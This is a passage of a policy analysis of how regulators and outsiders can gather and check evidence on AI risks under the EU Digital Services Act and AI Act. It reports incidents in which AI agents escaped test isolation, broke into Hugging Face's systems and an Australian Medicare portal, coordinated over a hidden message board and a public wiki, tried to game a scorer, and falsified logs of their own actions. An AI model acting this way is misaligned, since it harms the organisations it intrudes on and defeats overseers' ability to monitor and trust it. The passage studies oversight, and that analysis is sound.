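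The second overview has the same limits. It draws on the risk reports of 25 services, along with audits, studies and civil society submissions. It includes statements such as Booking.com's that ill-intentioned users may try to promote illegal products on its site. Such a statement shows that a harm is possible, which few would dispute, but not how often it happens or how much damage it does.

The Board could not add up the companies' ratings because the companies use different scales. Watolla notes that in 2024 Snapchat rated severity on three levels and LinkedIn on five, while Google used no scale. Facebook rated the risk from child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before its safeguards and tier 2 after them, but a reader can't convert these tiers into a number of children or compare them with Pinterest's "low" rating for illegal content in general.

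The Board also includes some risks that companies did not report, if several independent experts corroborate them. This requirement is a sensible protection against weak claims, although the experts may all be relying on the same study. It may also delay the inclusion of a new risk that only one research team has found. The Board relies on companies' own accounts of risks for much of its overview, and these can appear without such corroboration. The Board expects the evidence to improve as researchers gain access to platforms' data.

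A platform is much better placed than an AI developer to replace such ratings with estimates. For the risk that adults approach children by message, it could estimate how many adults send these messages, how many children receive them and how many reply, then test how far a new default setting reduces each number. The harm to each child would still be hard to measure, but the company would be guessing at one factor instead of all four.

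## What do incidents and usage records add to the evidence on models?

Until recently, the evidence on whether people could lose control of an AI model came almost entirely from tests and expert judgement. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, although nobody had told them to. (An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions on a computer.) The damage was limited, but both companies had records of the intrusion, so investigators could study a real incident.

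### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company detected the intrusion itself, using software in which a language model sorts security alerts. It had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events and could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on or whose they were.

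OpenAI could have answered this from its records, but it had not yet connected them to the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July. OpenAI linked that activity to the attack the next day and told the public on 21 July.

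There had been earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests two days later.

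A developer's statement that it knows of no incidents is weak evidence unless the developer also explains how it looked for them. For about two months, OpenAI held records of agents breaking out of their restrictions, and some staff had seen part of the evidence, but the people responsible for responding did not understand what it meant.

### What the investigators could see

OpenAI investigated events from the first messages in May to the clean-up, and had the security firm CrowdStrike check key findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings from six days at OpenAI's offices.

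They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and from a copy of the improvised message board the agents had used. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The transcripts were especially useful for explaining why the agents attacked. Hugging Face's logs recorded only what the agents did, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. Many also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything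 that influenced it, but here the reasoning fits the messages the agents sent one another.

Wijk and colleagues also tested whether their records were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This shows that the messages and transcripts are consistent with each other, though OpenAI supplied both.

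Other weaknesses were harder to fix. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but skilful falsification would be harder to spot. This problem is new, because social network users can't normally rewrite the network's logs of what they viewed.

There was also far too much material to read. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise it. They caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. A second team could reduce this risk by analysing the same transcripts with another developer's model.

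OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it agreed the scope with them in advance. It could also remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some details about how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators could not run that model. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions matter more for a forecast than the exact sequence of events in July.

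Outsiders can be confident that the intrusion happened and that OpenAI's agents carried it out, because the victim published its own account before it knew who was responsible. What outsiders know about how many agents were involved and why they did it depends on OpenAI's records, which three outsiders examined under agreed conditions. The public has only OpenAI's explanation for why its staff didn't act sooner.

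### Incidents that the victims missed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

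Anthropic regards these cases mainly as failures in setting up the tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration made this untrue. That makes the incidents weaker evidence of a tendency to break rules than the Hugging Face attack. But in all four runs involving one of the organisations, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the system as real, and this did not make it stop. A newer, internal model did stop in a different test. Anthropic rightly cautions that three incidents in three different situations don't show that newer models behave better.

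In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), it got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government documents to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past runs. It informed the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

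Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the intrusion might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and conceded that waiting was a mistake.

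Outsiders had more evidence to examine when agents left traces in public. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers that anyone can edit, to store results and leave one another messages. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Anybody with the site's edit history could repeat the count. The agents' descriptions of themselves are weaker evidence that they came from OpenAI, though the company did send the European Commission an incident report.

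### What an incident proves

In these incidents, models broke into real systems without being asked to. One well-documented case is enough to prove that they can do this, just as one successful run proves a capability in a test. The incidents are better evidence than a test because the targets were real companies and a government portal with their usual defences.

It is also unusually easy to say what would have happened without the agents. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to break into Hugging Face, so there would have been no such attack that week. But when a criminal uses a model, investigators still have to work out what the criminal could have done without it.

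Incidents are much weaker evidence of how often the behaviour occurs. To calculate a rate, investigators need to know how many times it could have happened and how many times it did.

The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were 58% of the 1,200 that used the message board, but those 1,200 had already found a way around their isolation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the total was 30,000 (an assumed figure), about 2.3% joined the attack. Neither percentage applies to ordinary use, because most of these agents had impossible tasks, weakened safeguards and very large computing budgets.

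The 700 agents were not independent cases either. Agents joined because others had found a way in and shared it, so the attack is more like one incident involving 700 agents than 700 separate incidents. If one agent had not set up the board, most of the others might never have taken part.

Anthropic's review is a rare case in which the total number of runs was published. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But four of the six came from the same faulty test, and in most of the other 141,000 runs the model may never have had a route to a real target. The figure is therefore a fair summary of what Anthropic found in its old tests, but it would be a poor forecast of what Claude would do if it met an unprotected company system.

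OpenAI's wider review covered billions of runs, and the company has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Dividing these figures gives roughly one organisation for every ten million runs or more. This low rate can mislead, because one run can affect several organisations, many runs may have had no way to reach the internet, and the review was still finding cases.

Incident records also omit incidents that nobody detected. Statisticians sometimes estimate how many are missing by comparing two independent searches. Suppose developers find 30 incidents in their records and victims find 20 in theirs, with 5 on both lists. Victims found 5 of the developers' 30, or one in six. If they found one in six of all incidents, their 20 would imply a total of about 120. The two lists together contain 45 incidents, so about 75 would remain undetected.

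This method underestimates the total if both sides notice large incidents more easily, which seems likely. It also requires lists that nobody has. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents are useful for showing what can go wrong, but if the count rose to 88, that could mean either that agents had become worse or that more people were looking.

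Incidents can also help test claims about safeguards. OpenAI says the protections on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked what Claude did. Each company could check this by running its safeguards on the incident transcripts. But OpenAI has since used lessons from the attack to improve its monitoring, which may now catch that attack and still miss a new one. A fair test would therefore need cases that the designers had not seen.

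### The duty to report

Developers of frontier models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so there is no deadline for an incident that nobody has noticed.

If a rule like this had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August at the latest. That is more than three weeks before it wrote to the Australian government, but two months after the breach. Earlier detection would have helped more than a stricter deadline. And because the report goes to the regulator, the victim might not hear at the same time.

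It isn't always clear what a company must report. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious harm to property. An agent that breaks into a system, reads some files and leaves may cause no such harm, but the event would still be important evidence about the model. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

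One dispute over incident reporting has already arisen. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports, citing a Commission spokesperson, that OpenAI did not file a formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act leaves some doubt about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies briefed the Commission on their July incidents before announcing them. The AI Office is reportedly now investigating both companies.

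Mandatory reports would make the count of incidents more complete. If each report also stated how many runs the developer had searched, over what period and by what method, the AI Office could distinguish a developer that has few incidents from one that rarely looks for them.

### What conversation logs can show

Chatbot companies also hold records of ordinary use. Like social networks, they can sample conversations, label them and estimate how common a problem is. These records cover everyday harms much better than catastrophic ones, because a company can measure something that happens to thousands of people a week.

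In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often worrying conversations occurred in actual use, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It wrote definitions of these conversations and checked them with outside mental-health experts.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
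| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The last column uses the figure of 800 million weekly users that OpenAI gave that month. One person can appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added up.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. As with rare violations on a platform, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if only a tiny share of harmless messages is wrongly flagged. Counting users makes this worse, because each user sends many messages and each one could be wrongly flagged. Suppose software wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless messages, and one flagged message is enough to count a user. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week then has about a 0.1% chance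 of being counted by mistake, which is higher than the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania.

OpenAI's figure may still be right, since its software may be more accurate or may judge whole conversations. To interpret the estimate, readers would need to know the software's error rates and how much the estimate changes under a slightly different definition. The software can also miss people. Someone planning suicide may never mention it to a chatbot, and a message that looks harmless alone may alarm a person who has read the previous month's conversations.

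Experts can't supply a perfect standard for checking the software either. Clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's replies to such users were appropriate agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI used judgements like these to support its claim that an update intended as a safeguard had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. That reduction may well be an improvement, but the figures measure what ChatGPT wrote, and better replies don't always help the user.

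The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT causes mental illness. People already in distress may turn to it because it is available at any hour. OpenAI can't tell from its logs whether they would otherwise have called a friend or a crisis line, or talked to nobody. It could learn more by randomly varying a feature, such as how soon ChatGPT suggests professional help, and asking consenting users weeks later how they are. For people in acute danger, the company would need ethical oversight and could not withhold help it already knows is effective.

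### What reports of misuse leave out

Developers also search their logs for criminals and government-backed hackers. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A month later, Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases, and the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

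Such reports are good evidence that people misuse models in ways that tests had anticipated. They are less reliable as a measure of how much misuse occurs because, like a platform's removal counts, they include only what the company caught.

Some misuse does not appear in any developer's records, because people can run downloadable models on their own computers. Hugging Face used such a model to analyse the July attack because the safety filters on commercial models had blocked its requests. The model's developer would have no log of that analysis, and an attacker could use the same kind of model without the developer having a log of it.

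The reports also contain claims about how much models helped attackers. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that attackers were using its models to do familiar things faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities. A log shows what an attacker asked and what the model answered, so OpenAI could compare the answers with information already public. But the log doesn't show how long the attacker would have needed without the model. Speed can matter too, since a criminal who works five times as fast can attack five times as many companies.

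Outsiders can rarely check these accounts. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's report on the Chinese group lacked the technical details that would let other organisations look for the same attackers in their own systems. Developers have reasons to withhold such details, such as protecting victims and continuing investigations, but they could still share them confidentially with national cybersecurity agencies, which could compare them with what victims report.

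### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly users of its search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

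OpenAI will then have the same duties as other very large services, including a risk report that covers effects on minors and users' mental well-being. It must also open a public archive of the adverts on ChatGPT. The AI Act requires none of this in the same form. The Code's mandatory list covers only catastrophic risks and manipulation, so a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager fits much better under the DSA.

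It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it searches the web for only some of its answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that search users are only part of ChatGPT's audience and that the Commission may still have to decide how to treat the chat function. They see a case for including that function now, because Article 34 covers a service's "related systems".

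The answer matters for the mental-health estimates because a person may well tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in a conversation that involves no web search. On a narrow reading, OpenAI could leave those conversations out of its assessment and concentrate on how ChatGPT finds and presents information. The assessment would then omit some of the best evidence about ChatGPT's effects on well-being. A narrow reading would also be awkward to apply, since ChatGPT can use search for some replies in a conversation and not for others.

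Designation also gives researchers a legal way to obtain data from OpenAI. The right to publicly accessible data will probably help less than it does with a social network, because most ChatGPT conversations are private. Vetted researchers can also apply for non-public data. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that researchers could study how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, and whether this reduces visits to news publishers' sites.

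For the mental-health figures, a team could reasonably ask for the definitions, the software's error rates, and weekly estimates by country and age group, none of which would require access to individual conversations. To check the labels, clinicians would have to read a sample of the conversations, which are among the most sensitive records a company can hold. A regulator might allow this only in a secure facility, after OpenAI had removed names and other identifying details. Researchers could also request the results of experiments on safeguards, from which they could learn more about cause than from any number of additional conversations.

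None of this is likely to happen quickly. Katrin Weller of GESIS reported in mid-September 2026 that regulators had not yet approved any applications for non-public data, although Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using such access to study Google's AI summaries. The first group of services designated under the DSA published their risk reports about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's report would appear around spring 2028, but the Commission can demand the report and the underlying data much sooner.

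## Who can check a developer's claims about its model?

Researchers can apply for ChatGPT's data under the DSA, but the AI Act gives them no similar right to examine the model behind it. Under the Act, only the Commission can compel a developer to hand over documents or open a model for testing. Everyone else depends on the access the developer offers, unless it has published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds.

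| Checker | What it can see | What it can run | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The full model report and other documents it needs | Its own tests, with as much access as the developer's staff | Conclusions, but no business secrets |
| Government institutes | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Their own tests, sometimes before release | Results, within the terms of access |
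| Evaluators the developer chooses | The model and the information they need for a test | Tests before and after release | Findings, sometimes after a delay |
| Academics using the public product | The product's answers | Any test the product allows | Their own results |
| Anyone, if the weights are public | The model itself | Any test they can afford | Their own results |

### The AI Office

The AI Office starts with the model report, which signatories of the Code must supply unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The report must include the test results and explain how the developer ran and scored each test. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for releasing the model would no longer hold, so that the Office can check for them later. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, developers must usually update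 the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

A model report is the developer's own account. The random samples in it help, but five per test is very few. If a scoring mistake affected 10% of the runs, five samples would have only about a 41% chance of including an affected run (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). The Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. The Office can ask for more samples, and it would be wise to choose the runs itself from a complete list.

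If the report leaves questions open, the Commission can use *Article 91* of the Act to request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and used them the same month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq, which carries articles by law firms, gives 29 August. That is too late, because on 26 August Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests.

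Developers have to reply to the letters. Their title, "Simple request for information", probably caused the confusion. As Mondaq explains, a company can ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems, meaning products built on a model. Requests to developers of general-purpose models come under Article 91, under which the provider "shall supply the information requested". Before the powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that such requests would become mandatory, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

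A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The DSA caps fines for misleading information at 1% of turnover.

Accounts also differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq describes one set of requests about copyright and training data, which went to more than 30 companies, and another about safety and security. Mätzler likewise reports that developers of frontier models received additional questions. The safety requests therefore probably went to fewer than 30 companies.

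According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a Euractiv report, the Commission asked developers on safety how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give external evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice and how they monitor use after release. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies and had not named the companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Receiving a request does not imply that a company has broken the law.

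### When the AI Office can test a model itself

The AI Office can also evaluate a model, after consulting a board of national representatives. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows this when the developer's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts is one reason to open such an investigation.

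*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's source code, its weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record its tests, because a developer that saw the questions could train the next version to answer them.

With this access, the Office could repeat a developer's test on the same model or run a different one. It could also check whether the developer had used a weak set-up that made the model look less capable than it is. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if it finds initial evidence of an infringement.

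It is less clear how early the AI Office can step in. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But in October a Commission official said it would not apply the rules while a model was in testing, unless the model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (Punto Informatico) reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market, so even the official's reading could lead to legal disputes. If the official's position holds, the AI Office will often begin checking a model when the public is already using it.

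The Office also needs people and equipment. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, while the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, and it can hire independent experts. According to the German trade news site etailment, in September 2026 the Commission was also building its own secure test environments and was in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission did not say which models it would test there.

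The only reported uses of these powers so far are requests for information. By October the Commission had sent Anthropic and OpenAI further questions about the incidents involving their agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on 16 November about its enforcement work.

Employees may sometimes reveal more than any formal request would, because the Office can ask only for what it suspects exists. An employee might know that the company ran a test three times and reported the most reassuring result. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a tool that lets people who work with a developer report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. An anonymous tip is weak evidence alone, but the Office can use it to decide which documents to demand.

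### Government institutes

Until August 2026, the EU had to rely on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without agreeing on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no AI law to enforce, had already tested Mythos Preview directly.

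AISI's results are some of the best outside evidence on any frontier model because AISI designs and runs its own tests. When it reported that Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network, readers did not have to rely on Anthropic's tests. AISI has also tested models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter credit AISI's success to unusually high government pay, fast hiring and a team that seeks out specialists. Developers may also cooperate more readily with an institute that has no legal powers, since it can't fine them. But a developer can refuse access, offer an earlier version of the model or allow too little time for testing. If developers offered only the models they expected to do well, the published results would give too favourable a picture, even if every test was sound.

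### Evaluators chosen by the developer

The Code requires developers to use external evaluators but lets them choose which ones. Platforms also choose their own DSA auditors. This is a weakness in both cases, because an evaluator or auditor that wants more work has a reason not to offend its client.

Under the Code, an evaluator must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, or be under its management. The developer must provide enough access, time and computing power, and must not store or analyse the evaluator's tests without permission. Its model report must explain why it chose that evaluator and include any available report the evaluator wrote, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly what access they had, which makes it hard for a developer to present a rushed two-day evaluation as a thorough one.

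After release, developers must give "an adequate number" of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning, if any. They must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. A developer may delay publication of an evaluator's findings by no more than 30 business days, unless publishing them would materially increase the risk.

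These promises on publication apply to testing after release. Evaluators who test a model before release must agree to protect any confidential commercial information they need to access, and the Code sets no similar limit on how long a developer can delay publication of their findings. The public may therefore learn least about the tests that could have influenced the decision to release. The Code also doesn't define "adequate", and developers don't have to give free access to a model that is no riskier than an earlier one.

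Independence is hard to measure. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one developer may have a contract guaranteeing that it can publish whatever it finds, but a harsh report could still cost it that income. An evaluator that takes no money from developers avoids this problem, though it may have less experience with their newest models.

The AI Office is working on a system that would score evaluators on qualification and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and on 21 October published a report on the discussion. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the aim is for evaluators to have expertise in the risk, skill in testing, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested criteria for judging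 financial and management independence. The Office cautions that its views may change.

Scoring evaluators on expertise and independence would make a developer's choice easier to challenge, since a critic could ask why it had passed over a better-qualified or more independent candidate. But if the Office added the two scores together, great expertise could make up for close ties to the developer. The Office could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each score.

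The implementing regulation is more specific about experts whom the Commission hires itself. The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because a total ban could exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

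Developers have also offered closer access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator inside a company could watch how staff choose and interpret tests, and might learn of results left out of its reports. By late November the AI Office was seeking expert advice on such evaluations for a workshop, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

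The value of embedded evaluators will depend on who selects and pays them and whether they can publish without the company's approval. Evaluators who spend months alongside a developer's staff may also come to share the developer's assumptions. Rotating them would reduce that risk, but some of the knowledge they had built up would be lost.

### Academics and the public product

Most academics test the same product that customers use. They see its answers, but often not the model's full reasoning, and they can't switch off the safeguards. But they can choose questions that the developer never considered and publish without asking it first.

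Outside researchers are best placed to refute claims about safeguards. If a developer says its chatbot will not help with a dangerous procedure and a researcher gets it to help, one well-documented conversation disproves the claim. A researcher who fails shows much less, because somebody else may find a way. If the chatbot refuses every question, the researcher also learns almost nothing about what the model could do without its safeguards.

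Repeating a test on the public product can also be difficult, because the developer may update the model, change its hidden instructions or withdraw it.

The Code encourages developers to support academic research, but only as one of several examples of how to monitor a model. Nobody outside the company can use the Code to demand data or a particular version of the model. The AI Act gives researchers no right like the one in Article 40 of the DSA.

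The scientific panel comes closest to being able to check a developer's claims. It can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but at least a third of its members (20 of 60) must approve. The panel must also show that it couldn't do its work without the information, according to SpringLex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*. The Commission then decides whether to send the request. The procedure serves the panel's official tasks, so a university team can't use it for its own research.

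Academics also cannot make much use of the Act's formal complaint channels. Help Net Security notes that the public complaints tool excludes the duties of model developers. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel, and insiders can use the whistleblower tool. A researcher who finds a serious error in a model's risk assessment can publish the finding or write to the AI Office, but has no equivalent channel.

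### Models with published weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep that exact version. Two laboratories can run the same test on identical copies, even years apart, because the developer can't change the copies they hold. They can also study the model's internal workings or retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. The largest models need expensive hardware, so in practice only those who can afford it can run these checks.

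Testing a downloadable model alongside a closed one helps outsiders distinguish a faulty test from a changed model. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a developer publishes a test on which a downloadable model succeeds in 12% of attempts and the developer's own closed model in 40%. If outsiders run the downloadable model and also get about 12%, the test probably works as described. If they get 30%, the developer may have set up the downloadable model poorly, which would make its closed model look more exceptional than it is.

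Neither result confirms the 40%, because the closed model has different weights, training and safeguards, and only someone with access to it can repeat that part. Similar scores on an ordinary benchmark don't confirm it either, because two models can be equally good at mathematics but differ greatly in their knowledge of viruses or their tendency to break rules.

Downloadable models are still a useful baseline for judging how much a frontier model adds to a risk, because they stay fixed, whereas an older closed model may no longer be available.

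Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from the duties on systemic risk. Arab 48 notes that some open-source models are exempt from certain documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. The developer still has to assess the risks before release, which matters more for open models because the developer can't recall copies of the weights.

### Three claims that outsiders have tried to check

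How far outsiders can get depends on the claim, as three examples from Anthropic and OpenAI show.

Readers can't check Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an average of 4.3 critical mistakes in written virology plans. They would need the plans and the detailed marking scheme to recompute it, and a suitable version of the model to repeat Anthropic's trial. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues can't confirm the figure because it used older models and a different task.

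OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below "High" in AI self-improvement. METR, an outside evaluator, reached a similar conclusion but relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so errors in those scores could make both conclusions wrong.

Outsiders find it even harder to check how much a model already speeds up a developer's research, because the evidence is in the company's code and work records. Opinions are a poor substitute for that evidence. METR found that programmers worked more slowly with AI tools that experts had expected to save them time. The Code requires a model report to describe how the developer uses the model to build other models, but it doesn't require the developer to measure the time saved. A company could measure this by randomly assigning similar research tasks to staff with and without the model, and an embedded evaluator could check how the company ran the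 experiment.

The third claim concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Outsiders have found something new here. METR and Redwood Research read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and corrected press reports of why the agents attacked. Their analysis is considerably better evidence than a company's summary of its own failure, but they could not run the main model to see whether it would do the same again.

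OpenAI's later claim that GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its permissions in a test of similar behaviour is harder to assess. An outsider would need the test cases to judge how closely they resemble real work, and access to the model to try new cases. AISI had both for its cyber tests, because it wrote the tasks and ran the models itself.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence. A detailed marking scheme for a biological attack plan would show an attacker which mistakes to avoid. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers in training.

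These reasons justify withholding the test questions, but not the number of participants, the range of scores, the uncertainty or the number of times the developer ran the test. That information wouldn't help an attacker, and without it readers can't tell a reliable result from a lucky one. Yet the Code requires only that the public summary contain "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards.

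Security is a stronger reason to limit who can test a model. Each additional person with access to the weights, or to a version without safeguards, gives thieves another possible way to get the model. The Decoder reported that when journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect a model shared by a developer, a spokesman gave no specifics. The implementing regulation now requires the Commission to assess an expert's security before appointing them. The Code also lets evaluators work on the developer's premises or hardware, so they can run a model without taking a copy.

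Trade secrets are a weaker reason to keep evaluators out. A tester needs the model and enough computing power to find out whether it can break into a network, but does not need to know how it was built. That knowledge matters more for studying misalignment, because the way a company trained a model may explain why it misbehaves. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover the link between training and misbehavior.

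A regulator can examine secret material for the public, but the public then has to trust the regulator. The Commission must not disclose business secrets obtained in proceedings against a developer. It could still state which claims it had tested, how many runs it made and whether its results matched the developer's. This would give the public a second assessment of tests that are too dangerous to publish, without revealing the questions to attackers.
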